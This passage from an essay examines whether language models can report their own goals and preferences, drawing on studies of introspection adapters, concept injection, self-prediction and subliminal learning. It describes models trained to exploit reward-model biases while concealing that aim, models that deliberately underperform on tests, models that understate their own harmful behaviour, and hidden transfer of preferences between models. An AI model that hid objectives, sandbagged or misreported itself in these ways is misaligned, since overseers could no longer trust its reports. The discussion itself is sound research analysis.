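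This requirement may be too strict for preferences. Someone who says "coffee" when offered tea or coffee doesn't first inspect her desire for coffee. The desire leads her to say the word, and we would still say she knows what she wants. But she could also say that she has wanted coffee all morning and would walk to the next café to get some. A model that can only give the right word when asked the right question knows much less about its preference than she does.

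Training can also produce correct self-descriptions as a by-product. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to begin or continue its answers to 500 ordinary questions with arbitrary words. The model could then answer questions it had never seen about its own responses, such as "What will my first word likely be?" The researchers suggest that a model comes to treat what it would answer to a prompt as the answer to questions *about* that prompt.

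### An objective that stays hidden

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and not to reveal it. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. A reward model is biased if it gives high scores for features that don't make an answer better.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied a replica of this model. The replica's training included documents written for the purpose, demonstrations of the behaviour, and a further stage that discouraged it from disclosing what it was doing. Its answers to 100 general questions about itself disclosed 2 of 52 behaviours that exploited the biases.

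The model is in the same position as the bank clerk, even though its case looks like massive ignorance. Shenoy and colleagues used what they call an introspection adapter to get past the model's training in what to say. They made hundreds of variants of one language model and gave each a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single small add-on that made each variant describe its own behaviour when asked, and attached it to models it had not been trained on.

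With the adapter, the replica reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, so the network must have contained information about them that its ordinary answers left out. But the adapter also changes the model, so it is hard to say whether the report is the model's own. The adapter might have learned to read the information from the network, rather than getting the model to disclose it.

The adapter's reports aren't always reliable either. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33% of the answers described deliberate underperformance. But so did about 16% of the answers when it was attached to comparable models that didn't behave this way.

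Even with the adapter, the replica never said that it was trying to get high scores from reward models, an aim that would explain all 52 behaviours. It may have had this aim and been unable to report it. The adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model, which would be poor preparation for finding what dozens of behaviours had in common. Or the model may have had no such aim and only acquired 52 separate habits. One of the 16 behaviours it admitted to is evidence against this second explanation, because the model had never been directly trained in it and seems to have extended its training to a new bias. We would expect a system with a general goal to do this, but one example is weak evidence.

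*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, describes a way to look for a goal whether or not the model mentions it. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers identified the pattern of internal activity that tends to make the model say that word, immediately or later. They averaged across a thousand texts to find patterns that make a word available in general, not just in one sentence. They could then check whether a pattern was active when the model wasn't saying the word.

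They found the words "reward" and "bias" active in a model trained to appease the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" active in another that tended to write malicious code. This suggests that the models' silence was more like the clerk's than like ignorance, since the relevant words were available to them. But having a word active is not the same as reporting a goal. The woman who takes her books home might have the word "leaving" run through her head every evening and still not know that she is settled on leaving.

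The same research gives some reason to expect goals that a model can't put into words. The patterns linked to words make up only a small part of a model's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently and draw many inferences automatically, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning. So a goal that worked entirely outside these patterns might shape a model's style or simple choices, but would probably guide a long plan poorly.

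### Answers that would fit any model

The models discussed so far had unusual training. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well ordinary models predict their own behaviour. The study used nine models, three of them in two versions, and nine sets of tests. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, in each of many school and university subjects. The researchers then asked the model to predict these rates and checked whether its predictions identified the situations in which it behaved worst.

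| Who answered, and about whom | Information given | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description | .04 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | .24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | The exact test questions | .28 |
| Other models, each about itself | The exact test questions | .35 |

The models predicted their own behaviour no better when the question was about them than when it was about AI in general. When they had seen the test questions, their answers fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (.25 for other models, .27 for their own). A model made better predictions when given a record of its own past behaviour, but another model could use the same record to predict that model's behaviour better than it could itself.

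These results resemble Nisbett and Bellows's finding that people explained their judgements of a job applicant much as outsiders would. Generic answers can be accurate, but the models' mostly were not.

The models may also have been trying to make a good impression, or at least have learned to give answers that do. For harmful behaviours, they gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar accept that they can't fully distinguish ignorance from misreporting. But understatement alone wouldn't produce such low correlations, because a model that reported half its true rate each time would still rank the situations correctly. The ranking would be lost only if the model gave nearly the same answer every time, as some did when they denied that they would ever give way to a user.

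Predicting one's own failings is also harder than stating one's aims. A teacher may know that she is trying to be fair to every pupil but not know how often she gives in to the ones who argue. So these results cast doubt on a model's statement that it would never do a certain thing, but they are weaker evidence about whether it can say what it is trying to do.

Other research suggests that models have some self-knowledge. In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained models to predict their own responses in hypothetical situations, and these models predicted those responses better than other models trained on the same data. Critics reply that a model is good at predicting any model similar to it, so it could predict itself best without privileged access to its own states. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence for such access mixed.

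### Something, but not what

A man who walks into his kitchen and can't remember what he came for knows that he has an intention but not what it is. The closest parallel in language models comes from experiments in which Lindsey inserted "thoughts" into Anthropic's Claude models.

Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity when someone asked it about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words. He used the difference as a representation of dust. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added this representation to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the right concept about 20% of the time, before it had written anything that could have revealed the answer. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

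In one failed trial, the injected word was "ocean" and the model's output was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept was clearly affecting what the model wrote, but the model reported no injected thought.

Lindsey also injected random patterns. The model detected 9 out of 100, and he could see no regularity in the words it gave for them. Like the man in the kitchen, it may have been aware of something without knowing what it was. But nobody knows what a random pattern means to a model, so there may have been nothing for it to identify.

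Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such a model is detecting its own internal states. They repeated the experiment on other models, because people outside Anthropic can't run it on Claude, and added a third kind of trial. In these trials they told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept, and left its internal activity alone. Two models that had seemed to detect injections often reported an injected thought here as well. They still couldn't tell the two cases apart when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may have noticed only that something was odd, so passing Lindsey's test doesn't show that they can introspect. The paper leaves open whether they can.

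If they are right, a goal that a system has had throughout its training wouldn't seem odd to it. Shenoy and colleagues' results fit this. They used two behaviours that the models never disclosed under ordinary questioning. With the adapter, a model described the behaviour in 22% to 26% of its answers when it had acquired the behaviour after the researchers trained the adapter, but in 8% to 10% when the behaviour had been there from the start. The adapter may work better for reporting what has changed in a model than what the model has always been like.

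A report can also be partly right about content. Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on nine models that complied with harmful requests if the requests were in code. It identified the willingness to comply at least once in seven of them, but it never mentioned the code.

### The right choice for an unknown reason

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) studied whether a model can say how it weighs the considerations behind its choices. The researchers trained models to choose on behalf of 100 characters. For example, a model had to pick a washing machine for Gregor Samsa, who cared about five features such as noise and price. The researchers had set at random how much he cared about each, so the model could not infer this from common sense. The training data included his choices but not the reasons for them.

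In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to rate how heavily it had weighed each feature, from −100 to 100. The model couldn't see its earlier choices, so it couldn't work out the weights from them. The researchers compared its ratings with the weights that best explained its choices.

| Qwen3-32B | Choices match the character's preferences | Ratings match the choices |
|---|---|---|
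| Earlier in training | .82 | .25 |
| Later in training | .92 | .83 |

Earlier in training, the model already chose well based on preferences it could barely report. Nobody had trained it to hide or describe them, so its poor reports were probably not a trained response. This is better evidence of real ignorance than the model with the hidden objective provides. Smaller models of the same family also learned to choose well, but they never learned to report the new preferences accurately. Two of them tended to report the weights backwards, and the researchers can't yet explain why.

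But the early model may have been better able to report its preferences than these results suggest, because they come from models that had to answer immediately. In a single run where the model could reason first, its ratings stayed fairly accurate throughout training. A person who can't say offhand how much she cares about noise might find out by imagining a few washing machines and noticing which she would buy. The model may have done something similar, in which case it was learning about its preferences by interpreting itself, as Carruthers thinks people do.

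Atkinson and colleagues also examined the series of layers through which each model processes text. In models that reported their preferences well, the same layers mattered most for choosing and for reporting. In models that reported badly, the layers that mattered most for choosing came later. The researchers suggest that these models stored their preferences in layers too late for the mechanisms that produce verbal reports to use them. In support of this, a medium-sized model reported its preferences much better when the researchers trained only its earlier layers.

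This is a promising way to distinguish self-knowledge from learned talk. If the report draws on the same parts of the network as the choice, their agreement isn't a coincidence. So far, the method can distinguish groups of models but can't show that any single model has self-knowledge, and it has been tried only on simple preferences of invented characters. The model may know how Gregor Samsa would choose in the way an actor knows how his character would, so it is still unclear what the model could report about its own preferences.

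In another experiment, Lindsey gave Claude a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that word, it usually said it was an accident. But if he had added the pattern for "bread" to its internal activity *before* the word appeared, it was more likely to say it had meant it. Adding the pattern afterwards didn't have this effect.

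The model therefore seems to draw on its earlier internal state, and not just the text, when it reports what it meant to say. That state is hardly an intention in the full sense, but it is the kind of state that a report of an intention should depend on. However, when the model accepted "bread" as its own word, it also made up an explanation of why the word had occurred to it, and this was no better than the explanations people gave for choosing a face they had actually rejected.

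Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this may not be an accurate report of why they answer as they do, since models sometimes misdescribe the method they used even for a calculation. We can test written reasoning the way Nisbett and Wilson tested people. If adding a hint to a question changes the model's answer, its reasoning should mention the hint.

### A preference passed on through numbers

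A model can also acquire a preference from another model without any sign of it in the training material. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and then had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on these numbers came to prefer the same animal. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general result, though the size of the effect varied by animal.

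The effect occurs with ordinary text as well as numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher model rephrase ordinary text and trained student models on the results. This raised the students' preference for the teacher's favourite animal by up to 19 percentage points, sometimes even when the text expressed dislike of that animal.

A student could hardly know where its preference came from, because nothing it read would identify the source. Similarly, Maria can know she wants a cake without noticing that the bakery smell made her think of one. A student that names the panda as its favourite animal is reporting its preference correctly, and it might also give reasons for liking pandas. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that this sort of training can affect both which image students choose and the words they use to explain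 their choice. So the explanation may change along with the preference and still leave out what caused both changes.

It is doubtful that the student has copied a *goal*. To show that it had, researchers would need to test whether it works around obstacles. For example, they could ask a student that prefers pandas to plan a day out, tell it that the pandas had moved to another zoo, and see whether it changed the plan. The published effects are mostly changes in which animal a model names, picks or depicts. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used students to interpret the text prompts for an image generator, which then produced the students' preferred animal more often. The preference had spread to a new kind of output, but this doesn't show that either model was working towards an outcome.

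Research on the mechanism also suggests a tendency. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a single steering vector accounts for the transfer, so the student may acquire a constant push towards one animal. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the push disappears when researchers retrain the whole network instead of a small add-on. One model trained with a standard opening instruction ("You are Qwen...") showed no sign of the preference without it. Paul's umbrella habit similarly depends on the stand by the front door.

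Some hidden transfers are less fragile. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a related method in which researchers select seemingly unrelated examples from existing data instead of having a teacher write new ones. Training on these examples can make quite different models more inclined to flatter users or misbehave. But a model could become more inclined to flatter without having the goal of pleasing anyone.

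The student also differs from the baker's apprentice, who knows that she is copying her teacher and assumes that he has a purpose. The student is never shown the teacher favouring an animal, so it has no act to imitate and no purpose to infer. Even if the teacher did have a goal, these experiments wouldn't show that the student had acquired the goal itself rather than just one of its effects.

### When learned talk changes behaviour

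A model trained to state principles can sometimes come to act on them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They didn't train it to behave differently when nobody interrupted, but its behaviour improved then too. Patterns for words such as "honest" became active as it worked, and removing them largely undid the improvement.

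If this model said it was trying to be honest, it would be repeating what it had learned to say, but what it had learned to say would also be guiding its actions, so the report would depend on the right internal state. Velleman's original theory of intention has a similar structure, since he thought an intention was an expectation that helps bring about what it predicts. A shop assistant who keeps telling customers he is there to help may likewise help them partly because he says so.

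Training a model to describe itself can also make its description out of date. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour, and the models became better at predicting the behaviour in those records. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that even if a language model's report of its goal were accurate and well-grounded, it wouldn't be self-knowledge in the sense that matters between people. Someone who says "I intend to hold the dinner on the 12th" makes a commitment, which others can challenge, and they can blame her if she drops it without good reason. He thinks a language model lacks the standing to make such a commitment, and that getting better at describing itself couldn't change this, because standing depends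 on its place in a practice rather than on what it can do. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system that place.

He is right that people who say what they intend are usually doing more than describing themselves, which is why a hotel manager wants the organiser, and not just her agent, to confirm the booking. But the investigators of the break-in need an answer that would have been different if the agents had had a different goal. They don't need the agents to commit themselves to anything.
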